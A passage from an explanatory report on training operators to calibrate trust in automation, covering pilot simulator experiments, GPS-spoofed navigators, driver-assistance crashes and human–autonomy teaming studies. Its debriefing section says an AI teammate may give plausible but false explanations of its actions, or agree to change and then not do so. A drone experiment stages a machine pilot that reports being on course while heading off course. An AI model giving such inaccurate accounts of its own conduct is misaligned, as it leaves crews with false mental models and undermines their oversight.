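In another surprise scenario, the airspeed indicator slowly began to read too low. Both groups took about two minutes to identify the problem, with no significant difference. Practice with unpredictable engine and rudder problems therefore did not make pilots measurably quicker to recognize a faulty instrument. Similarly, in the AutoCAMS research, students who had experienced missed faults did not check diagnoses more carefully. These results suggest that handling surprise may not be one general skill.

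### Autopilot failures in a full-motion simulator

Van Leeuwen applied a similar method to automation, using the same Delft simulator. Pilots call an event an automation surprise when they notice the automation doing something they do not understand. Van Leeuwen cites a survey in which Dutch airline pilots reported about three of these events a year. Van Leeuwen also cites a US Federal Aviation Administration working group that found errors in selecting autopilot modes in 27% of the accidents it reviewed.

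In two hours, twenty private pilots qualified to fly on instruments learned to use a modern autopilot and faced five failures twice each, including a jammed elevator motor, a blocked airspeed probe and a failed navigation receiver. Ten pilots had to diagnose each failure themselves the first time. The instructor then explained it, and they flew it again. The other ten learned the cause and the procedure before each failure.

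In the test on the same day, pilots flew six flights with one failure each. Four of the failures were new, and two had appeared in the training. Van Leeuwen measured how soon pilots first did something relevant with the autopilot, how soon they chose the most automated setting that still worked, and how much of the flight they spent in that setting.

The pilots who had practised diagnosis did slightly better on the new failures, and those who had learned procedures did slightly better on the repeated ones. Van Leeuwen had predicted this pattern, but none of the overall differences was statistically significant. With ten pilots in each group, the experiment had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation, about the size van Leeuwen observed. An 80% chance would require roughly 64 pilots per group.

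Individual flights give a mixed picture of what the pilots understood:

| Failure in the test | Pilots who had practised diagnosis | Pilots who had learned procedures |
|---|---|---|
| GPS stops working without an alert (new) | 3 of 10 ended up in the wrong place | 5 of 10 ended up in the wrong place |
| Compass sensor fails (new) | All identified the cause or its effects | None identified the cause, and 3 missed the effects too |
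| Aileron motor jams (new) | 6 of 10 identified neither cause nor effects | 3 of 10 identified neither |
| Elevator motor jams (repeated) | 4 of 10 identified neither | 2 of 10 identified neither |

On the flight with the jammed aileron motor, the median time to a first reaction was 12 seconds for the pilots who had practised diagnosis and 31 seconds for the others. This was the only significant difference on any single flight, and it could be due to chance because there were so many comparisons. Oddly, the group that reacted sooner also understood less. Perhaps those pilots had learned to intervene as soon as the autopilot misbehaved, before they knew why. That would often be safe, but it is a different skill from knowing the autopilot's limits.

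The elevator failure was nearly identical to one that every pilot had flown twice that day, yet six of the 20 could not say what had gone wrong or what effect it had. Practising a failure therefore did not guarantee that pilots would recognise it a few hours later.

Differences between the two studies may explain why varied practice helped so much with engines and so little with an autopilot. Landman's pilots were professionals who practised one physical principle and then needed it in the test. Van Leeuwen's pilots were learning an unfamiliar autopilot, and some were confused about its modes before anything failed. They averaged fewer than seven correct answers out of ten on a written test of how it worked. Those asked to diagnose failures solved only 42% of the training problems at the first attempt, reported much greater mental effort and seldom used the method they had been taught. A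 failed GPS and a jammed motor also share no principle as simple as uneven thrust. Learners may need a good knowledge of how a system normally behaves before they benefit much from diagnosing its failures.

None of these pilot experiments measured calibration, because none asked pilots how reliable they thought a system was. The studies of the 747 pilots and of uneven thrust measured task performance, and the uneven-thrust study also collected ratings of surprise and understanding. Van Leeuwen came closer by measuring reliance. Pilots lost marks for switching off an autopilot function that still worked or continuing to use one that had failed. But they also lost marks if they could not find the right button, so the scores did not reflect reliance alone.

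### Navigators who followed a false position

Ship navigators also depend on automated information that can fail without an alarm. In 2023 the ferry Marco Polo ran aground off Sweden after its captain and another officer relied on a faulty GPS. As shipping companies develop vessels that people will supervise from shore, operators will be even less able to check this information by looking out of a window.

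Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies of autonomous ships in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*. They recommend simulator training, including scripted faults that help operators build accurate mental models. But they warn that simulator training can foster "implicit trust" in automation, so that trainees accept what the equipment shows without checking it. More practice would then make understanding worse, which would be a serious problem for the training hypothesis.

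*Future of Maritime Autonomy* (Palbar Misas, Hopcraft and Tam, 2022) describes the original version of a University of Plymouth workshop, held with 60 navigation students. Teams of five or six kept watch on a simulated ship's bridge off Land's End while a mock cyber-attack shifted the ship's satellite position by a further 300 metres every two minutes. The students took eight minutes on average to notice, by which time the displayed position was wrong by 1.2 kilometres. A radar image laid over the electronic chart would have shown that the coastline no longer matched.

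In a questionnaire beforehand, 82.5% of the students said they trusted their navigation systems only slightly, and 12.5% said they trusted them strongly. Palbar Misas and colleagues infer that many navigators are subconsciously inclined to trust a system during familiar work, whatever they say about it. The students' behaviour did differ from their stated trust, even though the questionnaire was about cyber-security and might have put them on their guard. But slow detection has other possible causes. Several teams did not think of using the radar or compass as a check, and students who did become suspicious said they did not know how to confirm the position. These students lacked skill in checking, which a different level of trust would not change.

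The researchers later repeated the exercise with serving navigators. The younger ones were about as slow as the students, but the senior ones noticed the drift almost at once, told the rest of their team within 15 seconds and then fixed the ship's position by radar. This supports the view that practice in checking helps, although the senior group was tiny. Its answers to a question about trust split one-third to two-thirds, so it may have had as few as three members. The senior navigators also said that they might have missed a slower drift, or one that began during a change of course.

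In the enlarged study, the researchers suggested that trust might have been high partly because an instructor had set up the simulator. Cadets see the instructor as an authority and may assume that the equipment is correctly adjusted. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. They used the simulator only to observe trust, and had no comparison group without simulator training or with an instructor who sometimes set up the equipment wrongly.

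Zhang and colleagues state the result more firmly than this evidence allows. They write that the instructors' preparation partly caused the bias, but the original study raises this only as a possibility. They also report that 20% of participants were neutral on whether training improved trust calibration and 5% disagreed that it did. The survey had instead asked cadets whether mariners needed training to detect, report and stop a cyber-attack, and 75% said they did. The cadets answered before entering the simulator, and several later said that their first impression had been wrong.

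The navigator study compared stated trust with behaviour, which the pilot experiments did not do. It did not measure whether that trust was well calibrated, because "slightly trust" does not correspond to a particular failure rate and the researchers tested only one kind of navigation failure. The study gives good reason to teach cadets to cross-check a position, but it is weak evidence that simulator training had taught them not to cross-check.

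### A simulator whose automation fails realistically

Simulator fidelity usually means how closely a simulator resembles the real vehicle, including its cockpit, motion and outside view. For learning the limits of automation, it matters more that the simulated automation fails under the same conditions as the real system, shows the same misleading readings, and gives no warning when the real system would give none.

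In Van Leeuwen's simulator scenario, a blocked static port, an opening used to measure outside air pressure, froze the altitude on the main display and made the airspeed unreliable. The autopilot's vertical navigation never levelled the aircraft off. The standby instrument still read correctly, so pilots could discover the failure by noticing that the two displays disagreed, as they could in a real aircraft. If the simulator had merely disconnected the autopilot and sounded an alarm, pilots could have practised the response but not the search for the cause. Boeing's early tests of MCAS had this weakness because they left out the false warnings.

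By contrast, a realistic cockpit may add little to training. The pilots in Landman's study sat in a mock-up of a jet airliner that flew like a small propeller aircraft, yet half an hour of varied practice made a large difference. The simulator reproduced the relation between speed, thrust and control, which was what they needed to learn.

Simulating automation failures realistically requires data that training organisations may not have. Flight Safety Foundation describes a similar problem with stalls. If a simulator does not model a full stall accurately enough, US rules allow pilots to use it only to practise the approach to a stall. Simulator makers often lack the aircraft manufacturers' data they need to improve the models. For automation, they would need data on how the real software responds to bad inputs. The manufacturer may not share this data, or may never have tested the combination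 of inputs that later causes an accident.

Simulators also cannot easily reproduce the long periods in which nothing goes wrong. Van Leeuwen's pilots met five kinds of failure in two hours, while the airline pilots in the Dutch survey reported three automation surprises in a year. Pilots in a simulator expect trouble, so they are unlikely to be as unprepared as a crew on a routine flight. The form of the trouble may still surprise them, and van Leeuwen's pilots rated the new failures at around 7 out of 10 for surprise.

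### How long the learning lasts

Regular training evidently preserves responses to familiar emergencies, since all 18 Boeing 747 pilots handled the standard versions correctly. Much less is known about how long the more flexible understanding that unpredictable practice is meant to produce lasts. Landman's group tested pilots soon after practice, and van Leeuwen tested them on the same day. Neither retested them after a month or a year, so the large benefit in the uneven-thrust experiment has not been shown to last a full day. The longest comparable interval in the AutoCAMS research was a week, and those participants were not professionals.

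Airline pilots return to the simulator regularly, so an instructor could fairly easily include an unannounced automation failure in a later session and compare pilots who had trained in different ways. The same test would work for pilots who took the simulator course required for the 737 MAX's return to service.

Repetition may prevent forgetting, but it also makes training more predictable. Van Leeuwen notes that training organisations have a limited number of scenarios, so pilots who have worked for some years increasingly know what to expect in refresher sessions. Repeating a scenario can keep a procedure fresh while giving pilots less and less practice in recognising when to use it. To avoid this, instructors would have to keep changing how failures appear, but researchers have not yet established how much variation is best or how early in training to introduce it.

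## Drivers learning the limits of driver-assistance systems

Someone who buys a car that steers itself on the highway can switch the feature on during the drive home without taking a course or passing a test, whereas airline pilots return to the simulator throughout their careers. Most drivers learn the limits of such a system from a written description, if they read it, and from experience on the road. Drivers learn something from both, but neither is a good way to learn about limits they rarely encounter.

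### What partial automation leaves to the driver

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a speed the driver sets and slows the car to keep its distance from a vehicle ahead. Partial driving automation adds automatic steering within the lane. SAE International, an engineering body whose scale US regulators use, calls this combination Level 2. The driver still has to watch the road, notice hazards the system misses and take over immediately.

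Driver-assistance systems are now common. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites a study of nine carmakers that account for 80% of the US passenger fleet. Of their 2023 models, 68% had adaptive cruise control (ACC) and 54% could also keep the car centred in its lane.

Owners can learn to use a driver-assistance system by reading the manual, asking for a demonstration at the dealership or trying it on the road. To use the hands-free mode of Ford's system, BlueCruise, an owner needs a subscription and must initially agree to share driving data with the company. An owner can meet both conditions without knowing what the system cannot do.

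The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, surveyed owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers. The share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% for one manufacturer to 52% for another, although all these systems need constant supervision. Drivers of all three makes get little formal instruction, so a difference this large probably has more to do with how the systems behave, how the companies sell them and who buys them than with training.

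### A stopped car on Interstate 10

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of a road in San Antonio, Texas, and killed the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at about 75 mph, and neither the car nor its driver braked or steered. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda had been in the line of sight for about 12 seconds. The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station.

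The NTSB concluded that the driver's experience with the car was not a factor. He had bought it new, driven it nearly 12,000 miles and showed that he knew the BlueCruise system when he spoke to Ford staff after the crash. The investigators attributed the crash to distraction caused by overreliance on the automation. If he relied on the system too much despite understanding it, training would have had little to correct.

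However, there is little evidence that he understood it. He declined an interview through his lawyer, and nobody tested what he knew. The owner's manual also left out the limit that mattered most. Above 65 mph, Ford's ACC does not slow down for a stationary vehicle, which Ford defines as one that the sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, and unnecessary sudden braking endangers the traffic behind.

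The car also had a separate emergency braking system. According to the manual, it could detect stationary vehicles at any speed the car could reach, though it might work less well at night. A careful reader could reasonably have expected the car to brake, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect such a system to react to a stationary car at highway speed in the dark.

Ordinary driving could even have taught him the wrong lesson. When traffic ahead slows to a halt, the sensors have already registered those vehicles as moving, so the 65 mph rule does not apply and the car can stop behind them. A driver who has seen this many times will naturally infer that the car stops for stationary vehicles. Few drivers ever come upon a vehicle already stopped in a highway lane. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) argue in *Trust in automated vehicles* that researchers should measure experience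 by the range of situations a driver has met, because someone who has met the same few situations repeatedly is still inexperienced. By that standard, 12,000 miles is poor evidence that the driver knew where BlueCruise would fail.

Knowing the limit would have helped the driver only if it had made him look at the road for longer. In the last five seconds he looked at it three times, for one second in total and at most 0.4 seconds at a time. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people watched very short clips of road scenes and missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time when only 1% of the clips contained a hazard. Even a driver who knows the limit may therefore miss a stopped car when glancing at an almost empty road.

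The investigators wrote little about how Ford named and sold the system, remarking only that marketing campaigns for Level 2 cars may contribute to drivers' misperceptions. Eight days after the San Antonio crash, another Mach-E in BlueCruise mode killed two people in Philadelphia, and its driver told police that the car was in "auto drive" mode. This suggests she believed the car was driving itself, but she had been drinking, and investigators could not establish how well she knew the system.

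### Three descriptions of the same cruise control

In an experiment published in 2013, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems, psychologists at Chemnitz University of Technology, controlled what drivers had learned, which a crash investigator can only guess. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes the design and results.

They divided 51 people into three matched groups of 17 and gave each group a different description of ACC. One description was correct, one was idealised and left out the problems that drivers would meet, and one added problems that would never occur. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated highway, with the same ACC, three times within six weeks.

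During each drive, participants also did an on-screen visual search task. Beggiato and Krems reasoned that drivers who expected a problem would neglect this task to watch the road, so the rate at which they completed it showed whether they expected one. The researchers could then compare drivers' knowledge with their behavior.

| Description of ACC | Attention to the road | Trust over the three drives |
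|---|---|---|
| Correct | Drivers cut back on the search task when a difficult situation arose, from the first drive | Rose steadily |
| Problems left out | Drivers cut back only after they had met the problem once | Fell steadily |
| False problems added | Drivers had become less watchful for the false problems by the second drive | Started lower, then rose |

All three groups ended up with similar mental models, close to that of the correctly informed group. Experience therefore corrected a bad description, but the drivers given the idealised description learned about each problem only by meeting it unprepared. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a highway the first encounter may end in a crash.

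The correct description changed drivers' behaviour as well as their questionnaire answers. Written information worked better here than in the AutoCAMS experiments, perhaps because the warnings were more specific. The AutoCAMS students had learned that their aid could fail, while the drivers had learned in which situations ACC would fail, so they knew when to look up. But cutting back on a search task shows only that the drivers were paying attention, not how well they would have braked.

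The trust results also weaken a commercial argument for not telling drivers about a system's limits. The idealised description raised trust only at first. Trust then fell as drivers met unexpected problems, and it did not recover. Drivers who knew about the same problems beforehand trusted the system more with each drive.

In a simulator study with 24 people, Forster and colleagues (2019) compared an owner's manual with an interactive tutorial. Participants who had used either one understood and operated the automation better than those who had received only general information. The groups were too small to show whether the manual or the tutorial was more effective. Operating the system correctly is, however, easier than recognising that it has reached a limit.

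### Limits that fade from memory

Beggiato and Krems found that drivers tended to forget problems they had read about but never encountered. This corrected their understanding when the problems were false, but on real roads it led them to forget problems the system did have.

Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, followed 15 drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control (ACC). The drivers read the relevant part of the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times in two months. Their trust and skill grew quickly and levelled off after the fifth drive, by which time they had driven 185 km in about three and a half hours. But the limits they had read about and not encountered tended to drop out of their mental models.

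Ten drives are far too few to justify forgetting a warning about a rare problem. If a limit causes trouble on one trip in 500, a driver has a 98% chance of making ten trips without any trouble, so ten such trips are almost no evidence against the warning. People evidently do not reason this way about warnings they read in a manual two months earlier.

Drivers learn a system's common limits on the road, whether or not they have read about them. They may learn about the rare limits only from the manual, and these are the ones they forget. By then their trust in the system has settled at a high level, and they have good reason to feel that they have finished learning. Even if Ford's manual had mentioned the 65 mph limit, a driver who read it once might not have remembered it 12,000 miles later.

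Secondary tasks can make this worse. Walker and colleagues point out that a driver who is busy with something else does not observe how the system behaves. If the car only just copes with a situation, such a driver may miss the reminder of the system's limits.

Beggiato recommends that the dashboard display remind drivers of the limits from time to time. This is cheap and sensible, but neither study tested it, and drivers may learn to dismiss the reminders as they do other messages. Carmakers would also have to revise the reminders whenever a software update changed the limits. Judging by the AutoCAMS experiments, a staged failure would probably make a stronger impression, but nobody can safely stage one on a public road.

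### Trust after a failure

A driver who experiences a failure should remember it better than a paragraph in a manual. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) measured how long this effect lasts. They used a simulated car with Level 3 automation, which lets drivers do other things but requires them to take over when prompted or when the system evidently fails.

The 40 participants had little or no experience of automated driving, and the researchers told them nothing about the system's limits. Each made three drives of about 15 minutes and could watch YouTube on a tablet. They rated their trust in the system eight times per drive, on a scale from 1 to 7, and wore glasses that recorded where they looked.

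In the first drive, the weather was sunny and the automation worked well. In the second, there was heavy rain, the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times, and participants believed that part of their pay depended on how well the drive went. Average trust fell from 5.7 to 3.8. Participants took over manually 3.3 times on average, up from 1.3, and spent 27% of the time looking at the video, down from 42%. Without any training, they noticed that conditions were worse and relied on the car less. Their trust therefore showed good resolution, although the rain and the drifting were obvious.

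In the third drive the car failed twice, each time swerving into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. The failures came early in the drive for half the participants and late for the other half. Trust fell immediately, by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference that could be due to chance. In the group with early failures, trust was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it recovered fully before the drive was over. These participants also watched the road more after the first failure, then returned to their earlier habits.

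Ebinger and colleagues regard the slow return of trust as a problem, because drivers lose the benefits of automation in the meantime, and they suggest helping drivers regain trust. The risk that trust returns too quickly seems more serious. A driver whose car has twice left its lane within a few kilometres has good reason to stay suspicious for longer than ten minutes. The participants had no explanation for the swerves, so they could not tell which conditions to watch for, and their only other evidence was the smooth driving that followed.

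One early failure had a more lasting effect in the 88-student AutoCAMS experiment, but those students knew how to check the aid and had been told to do so. The drivers were allowed to watch videos and would almost certainly notice a swerve. A failure may change people's habits for longer when they have also learned how to respond to it, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this.

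### Whether drivers act on what they know

Drivers' knowledge of adaptive cruise control (ACC) seems to matter when the system fails. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015), Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues studied 26 people, some of whom already used ACC, in a situation the system did not handle. The users' mental models influenced how they reacted, but their trust in the system had no effect.

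This finding complicates the second step of the Air Force hypothesis, because understanding was linked to behaviour directly and not through trust. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest effect of trust. The researchers also did not assign people to good or bad mental models, so those who understood ACC well may simply have been more careful drivers.

In the IIHS survey too, owners who were more comfortable treating their car as self-driving reported doing more things unrelated to driving while behind the wheel. Correcting the belief that the car can drive itself might change these habits, but people who want to use their phones may also talk themselves into that belief.

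Other evidence shows drivers ignoring rules they know. The NTSB cites a 2025 study of everyday driving in cars whose Level 2 systems require hands on the wheel. Drivers received a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph, which is too often for them to be unaware of the rule.

These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Every Level 2 driver can learn in a minute that they must keep watching the road, and repeating this instruction achieves little. Knowing that the car will not brake for a certain kind of obstacle gives the driver a reason to watch at a particular moment. The Chemnitz drivers had this more specific knowledge and acted on it.

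### Monitoring the driver and restricting the system

The NTSB expects little benefit from telling drivers to pay attention. Like Hawley, it doubts that people are good at supervising automation, and it adds that drivers familiar with a system can disengage on straight, quiet roads where it has always worked. It therefore wants cars to detect inattention and carmakers to design systems that keep drivers involved. One such design lets the driver steer along with the automation. The car holds its lane less precisely, which drivers can feel, and they stay more engaged.

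Driver monitoring has improved since the first fatal Level 2 crash that the agency investigated, in Williston, Florida, in 2016. The Tesla in that crash measured attention by whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, and it detected them there for 25 seconds in 37 minutes of automated driving. The Mach-E tracks the driver's eyes with a camera and sounds an alert if the driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds.

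The camera did not prevent the San Antonio crash. A 0.2-second glance at the road was enough to restart the five-second count, so the software classed the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds before the crash. In Philadelphia, the driver was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had a test driver do the same, the system recorded him as looking through the windscreen while he was looking at the phone.

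Carmakers can fix both weaknesses. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, already checks whether a car warns drivers when their glances away from the road add up to ten seconds within half a minute. The count restarts only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The San Antonio driver looked away for an estimated 14 to 20 seconds in roughly the last half-minute, so a monitor that followed this rule might well have given him more warnings.

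More warnings might not have saved him, though. He received two, 29 and 8 seconds before the impact, and went back to the screen after each. A monitor also cannot correct a driver's false belief about the car. The NTSB cites research by Victor and colleagues (2018) on drivers who see a hazard ahead but expect the automation to deal with it. Their eyes are on the road, so a gaze monitor would not warn them. They would brake only if they knew what the car will not do.

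If a system works only in certain places, drivers do not have to remember where they can use it. Ford's hands-free mode, for example, operates only on highways that the company has mapped and approved. The NTSB praised this feature, yet both crashes happened on approved roads. A speed restriction would have been more relevant, because the software allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, but above 65 mph the ACC would not slow for a stationary vehicle. If Ford had capped the hands-free mode at 65 mph, its drivers would not have needed to know about this limit, although the car would still have had to recognise the obstacle at lower speeds. The NTSB has asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that tie maximum speeds to what the systems can do.

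The argument for these measures over training is plausible, but the evidence is mostly indirect. The studies that the NTSB cites show that design affects attention, but they do not show that cars with better driver monitoring crash less, or compare monitoring with a course on the system's limits. Crash files are also a biased sample for judging training, because a driver who knew about a limit and braked in time does not appear in them.

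Restrictions work best for limits that software can recognise, such as a speed or a type of road. If the sensors fail to identify a stopped car, the software cannot hand over control in response to it, so drivers have to be watching the road and know that their own car may not stop. Monitoring can help keep drivers watching the road, but they will know about the limit only if they have learned it and still remember it.

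## People and autonomous machines training together

US military planners propose joint training for crews who will work with autonomous machines, in which people and machines rehearse the whole task together before doing it for real. Zacharias and colleagues recommend it as a remedy for lack of practice, which they count among the causes of misplaced trust. This is much more thorough than how most drivers learn their car's limits, which is alone and with nobody to check what they have learned.

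### What each side is supposed to learn

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) argues that people and autonomous systems must train together to become skilled across many missions, threats and environments. A machine may have different sensors from the people it works with, and may process sensor data in a way that no person would. Those people therefore cannot predict what it will do by asking what a person would do in its place.

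People and machines can also have different goals without anyone noticing. The Board cites airliner accidents in the 1990s in which the crew was trying to stay on the descent path to the runway while the flight computer was flying a go-around, the climb after an abandoned landing. Better pilot training can reduce such conflicts, but the Board suggests that future machines may also need information about the operator's goals.

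The Board suggests two ways to give people accurate expectations of machines whose behaviour changes with experience. Developers can supply a history of the machine's training and competence, much as a new unit uses a soldier's rank and service record to judge what to expect. The crew and the machine can also rehearse missions together, so that each learns what to expect from the other's behaviour. The Board cites no evidence on whether the description or the practice works better.

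Zacharias and colleagues want these rehearsals to cover both normal operation and "compromised behavior", with a range of adversaries and environments. The ship operator from the earlier example would practise with the aid in fog and in clear weather, and would see it misidentify ships. Engineers could also adjust the aid, for example by making it raise its alerts earlier if the operator needed twenty seconds to check an image in rehearsals.

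Much of this argument comes from research on human teams, which distinguishes "taskwork", the part of a job that people can do alone, from "teamwork", the part that requires coordination. Zacharias and colleagues list five teamwork skills from that research: leading, monitoring one another's performance, helping a colleague who is overloaded, adapting to events, and putting the team's goals first. Monitoring is the closest to calibrating trust, because a good team member notices when a colleague can't handle a task. Zacharias and colleagues offer little direct evidence about training with machines. They write that evidence "appears to suggest" that training can help calibrate trust, and cite one paper.

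Joint rehearsal could also reveal failures that nobody knew about and that instructors therefore could not have staged. In *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems*, Lyons, Clark and colleagues (2017) propose using training scenarios of varying difficulty to test the machine as well as the operator, because engineers cannot test every situation that an autonomous system might meet. Rare failures would still take hundreds of rehearsals to find.

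Some supporters of early practice expect it to build trust. In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (2023), Christianson, Cooke and Herdt, two of whom are serving US officers, want the armed forces to teach operators what AI systems can and cannot do, and to introduce the systems gradually through training. They write that using AI early in training will give operators confidence in it, and that repetition will strengthen their trust. Stronger trust is desirable only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. If a machine worked well in every rehearsal, repetition would also strengthen operators' trust in it under conditions that the rehearsals left out.

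### Why the Air Force report settled on simulation

Zacharias and colleagues chose a method of joint training by elimination. They started from a meta-analysis by McEwan and colleagues (2017), which combined 51 studies of 72 attempts to improve how human teams work. The attempts fell into four kinds:

- classroom teaching about good team behaviour, such as communicating clearly
- interactive workshops in which the team discusses its goals and problems
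- simulations in which the whole team acts out a scenario
- after-action reviews, in which the team discusses how it performed in real work

They reported that classroom teaching was ineffective, while workshops, reviews and simulation improved team performance to varying degrees. They reasoned that a machine without good language skills cannot take part in a workshop or a review, so simulation was the only feasible way to train people and machines as a team, at least in the near future.

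The meta-analysis supports less of this than it may seem to, because it studied teams of people and measured how well they worked together, not whether they knew where a machine would fail. The ineffective lessons covered good teamwork in general, so their results are little evidence about lessons on a specific system's limits. The Chemnitz drivers who had read an accurate description of their cruise control did act on it.

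A review is also possible when the machine cannot talk. An instructor can replay a recording of the mission, stop it where the machine went wrong, and show the crew what its sensors had detected. This would not be a conversation between teammates, but it could still teach the crew something about the trust envelope.

Zacharias and colleagues propose combining two existing kinds of simulation. Military trainers already run exercises in which thousands of real and computer-generated participants interact. They could add simulated autonomous machines to these exercises, so that people get to know the machines at a human pace. Developers of self-driving cars train their software among simulated pedestrians and other cars, much faster than real time. Developers of military machines could train their software with simulated crew members in the same way, if their models of human behaviour were realistic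 enough.

Only the first of these gives people any practice. A machine might rehearse a million times with simulated operators and become very good at working with them, while the real operator starts out knowing nothing about the machine.

### Debriefing a machine that can talk

AI systems can now discuss a mission at length, answer questions about why they did something, and respond when a person disagrees, so the reason for ruling out workshops and reviews no longer holds. A crew could ask its AI teammate why it turned north or what it took the radar contact to be, but the answers may not be true.

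A language model can produce a fluent explanation of a decision without reliable access to the process that produced it. In many designs, the model would be separate from the program that flew the aircraft, and would have to base its explanation on whatever records it had received. A crew that believed a plausible but false explanation would leave the review with a worse mental model than before, and with more confidence in it.

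In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, only participants who saw the correct answers learned which AI advisers to believe. Similarly, a review with an AI teammate probably requires somebody to establish what happened without relying on the machine's account. The Defense Science Board recommended that autonomous systems keep an unalterable, comprehensible record of the reasoning behind their actions. An instructor could compare the machine's explanation with that record and with the sensor data, and any discrepancies would be instructive.

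Reviews also work partly because people change what they do afterwards. A navigator who hears that the photographer needed the altitude sooner can provide it sooner next time. An AI system may agree to do the same and then behave as before, unless it stores the agreement or its developers update it. Crews would need to know whether to expect the system's behavior to change after a review.

The meta-analysis does not show whether such reviews improve calibration, because it covered only human teammates. An experiment could test this by having some crews question the machine after each mission, others only watch a replay, and others do neither, then testing all of them on failures they had not discussed. If the crews that questioned the machine caught fewer failures than those that watched the replay, the conversation would have done harm.

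### Drone crews and a pilot who was not a machine

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021, in *Human Factors*) reports the most direct experiment on training for teams of people and autonomous machines. The researchers recruited 60 people to work in pairs with a third team member, the pilot of a simulated drone. They told participants that the pilot was a computer program with limited language skills, but it was actually a researcher in another room following a script. This "Wizard of Oz" method lets researchers stage failures exactly when they want them.

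The team's job was to photograph targets on the ground. The navigator planned the route and sent the pilot any restrictions on speed and altitude. The photographer and the pilot then agreed on a speed and altitude that suited the camera settings. After getting a good picture, the photographer told the others, and the team moved on. They communicated by text message, so a late or missing message delayed the whole team.

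Each of the 30 teams had half an hour of instruction on slides and a 40-minute practice mission, followed by five more missions of the same length. The researchers assigned ten teams to each of three kinds of training:

- In the control training, teams learned their jobs and practised with the pilot's standard behaviour.
- In the coordination training, the pilot set a good example during the practice mission. It sent or asked for essential information after 20 seconds instead of 60.
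- In the calibration training, the slides described the pilot as still in development, prone to mistakes and in need of persistence. During practice it was slow to respond once, and a researcher suggested that it might be malfunctioning and that the participant should send the message again.

The first of the five missions went smoothly, and each of the other four contained two failures. Four of the eight failures were in equipment, such as a blank display or a broken message link. Three were errors by the pilot, such as misinterpreting messages or flying towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course. One combined both kinds.

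Johnson and colleagues expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with failures of the pilot, but neither prediction came true.

| Training | Equipment failures | Failures of the pilot | Trust in the pilot after the last mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | No better than control | Overcame more than control | No significant difference from control |
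| Calibration | No better than control | No better than control | Higher than both other groups |

The coordination teams also shared more information before being asked than either of the other groups. They photographed targets more efficiently than the control teams, but not significantly more efficiently than the calibration teams. The evidence on efficiency is weaker than it looks because the statistical test appears to have treated hundreds of targets as separate observations, although only 30 teams took part.

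Coordination training therefore improved performance without measurably changing trust, while other training changed trust but did not improve performance. This is a problem for the Air Force hypothesis that practice helps through its effect on trust. The coordination teams seem to have done better for another reason, perhaps because they exchanged information early enough to leave time to correct the pilot's misunderstandings, though the experiment did not test this.

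The experiment also did not measure whether "calibration training" made people's trust better calibrated. All three groups worked with an equally unreliable pilot, so if their trust differed, at least one group must have been badly calibrated, but the result does not show which. Participants rated the statement "I trusted the pilot" on a five-point scale, and these ratings, like the navigation students', cannot be converted into a failure rate. A longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill found no significant difference between the groups. The training apparently kept people trusting the pilot despite its failures, which is useful when they would otherwise give up on a machine that still helps them, but harmful when they ought to give up on it.

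The warning's weak effect on performance is consistent with the AutoCAMS experiments, in which experience with missed faults did not prepare students for a wrong diagnosis. The calibration teams had experienced only one delayed reply during practice, which did little to prepare them for a pilot that reported a false course.

The success of the coordination training is the better argument for joint practice. In earlier experiments with the same simulator, a computer pilot that communicated poorly seemed to make its human teammates share less information, while a skilled human in the same role made them share more. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on crews who work away from their vessels, similarly links poor shared awareness in human-autonomy teams to machines that fail to anticipate what others need. Johnson and colleagues found that when the computer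 pilot set a good example in one practice mission, it still affected the team in later missions, after the pilot had returned to its slower behavior.

Even so, the experiment compared three versions of joint training and had no group without it. Every team, including the control teams, practised with the pilot for 40 minutes. They practised on the same day as the test, with a human actor who could follow the script more flexibly than most real programs of the time.

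### Swapping jobs with a robot

Cross-training, in which team members take over one another's jobs for a while, is a well-tested form of joint practice in human teams. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, adapted it for a person and an industrial robot called Abbie. The person placed screws in three positions on a workbench, and Abbie drilled them. Some people prefer to place all three screws before any drilling starts, while others want Abbie to drill each screw as soon as it is in place.

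The 36 participants first trained with a virtual version of the robot. One of the experiment's two conditions used cross-training, which alternated between two phases. In the first, the person placed screws and the robot drilled, while the software counted what the person did in each situation to estimate what they would do next. In the second, they swapped roles. The software raised the value it assigned to each drilling action the person chose, and the robot placed screws according to its current estimate of the person's habits, so the person could see what it had learned about them. After each round, the software calculated a new plan for the robot.

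In the other condition, the person always placed screws and the robot always drilled. After each of the robot's actions, the person rated it as good, neutral or bad, and a standard learning program adjusted the robot's behaviour to increase its ratings.

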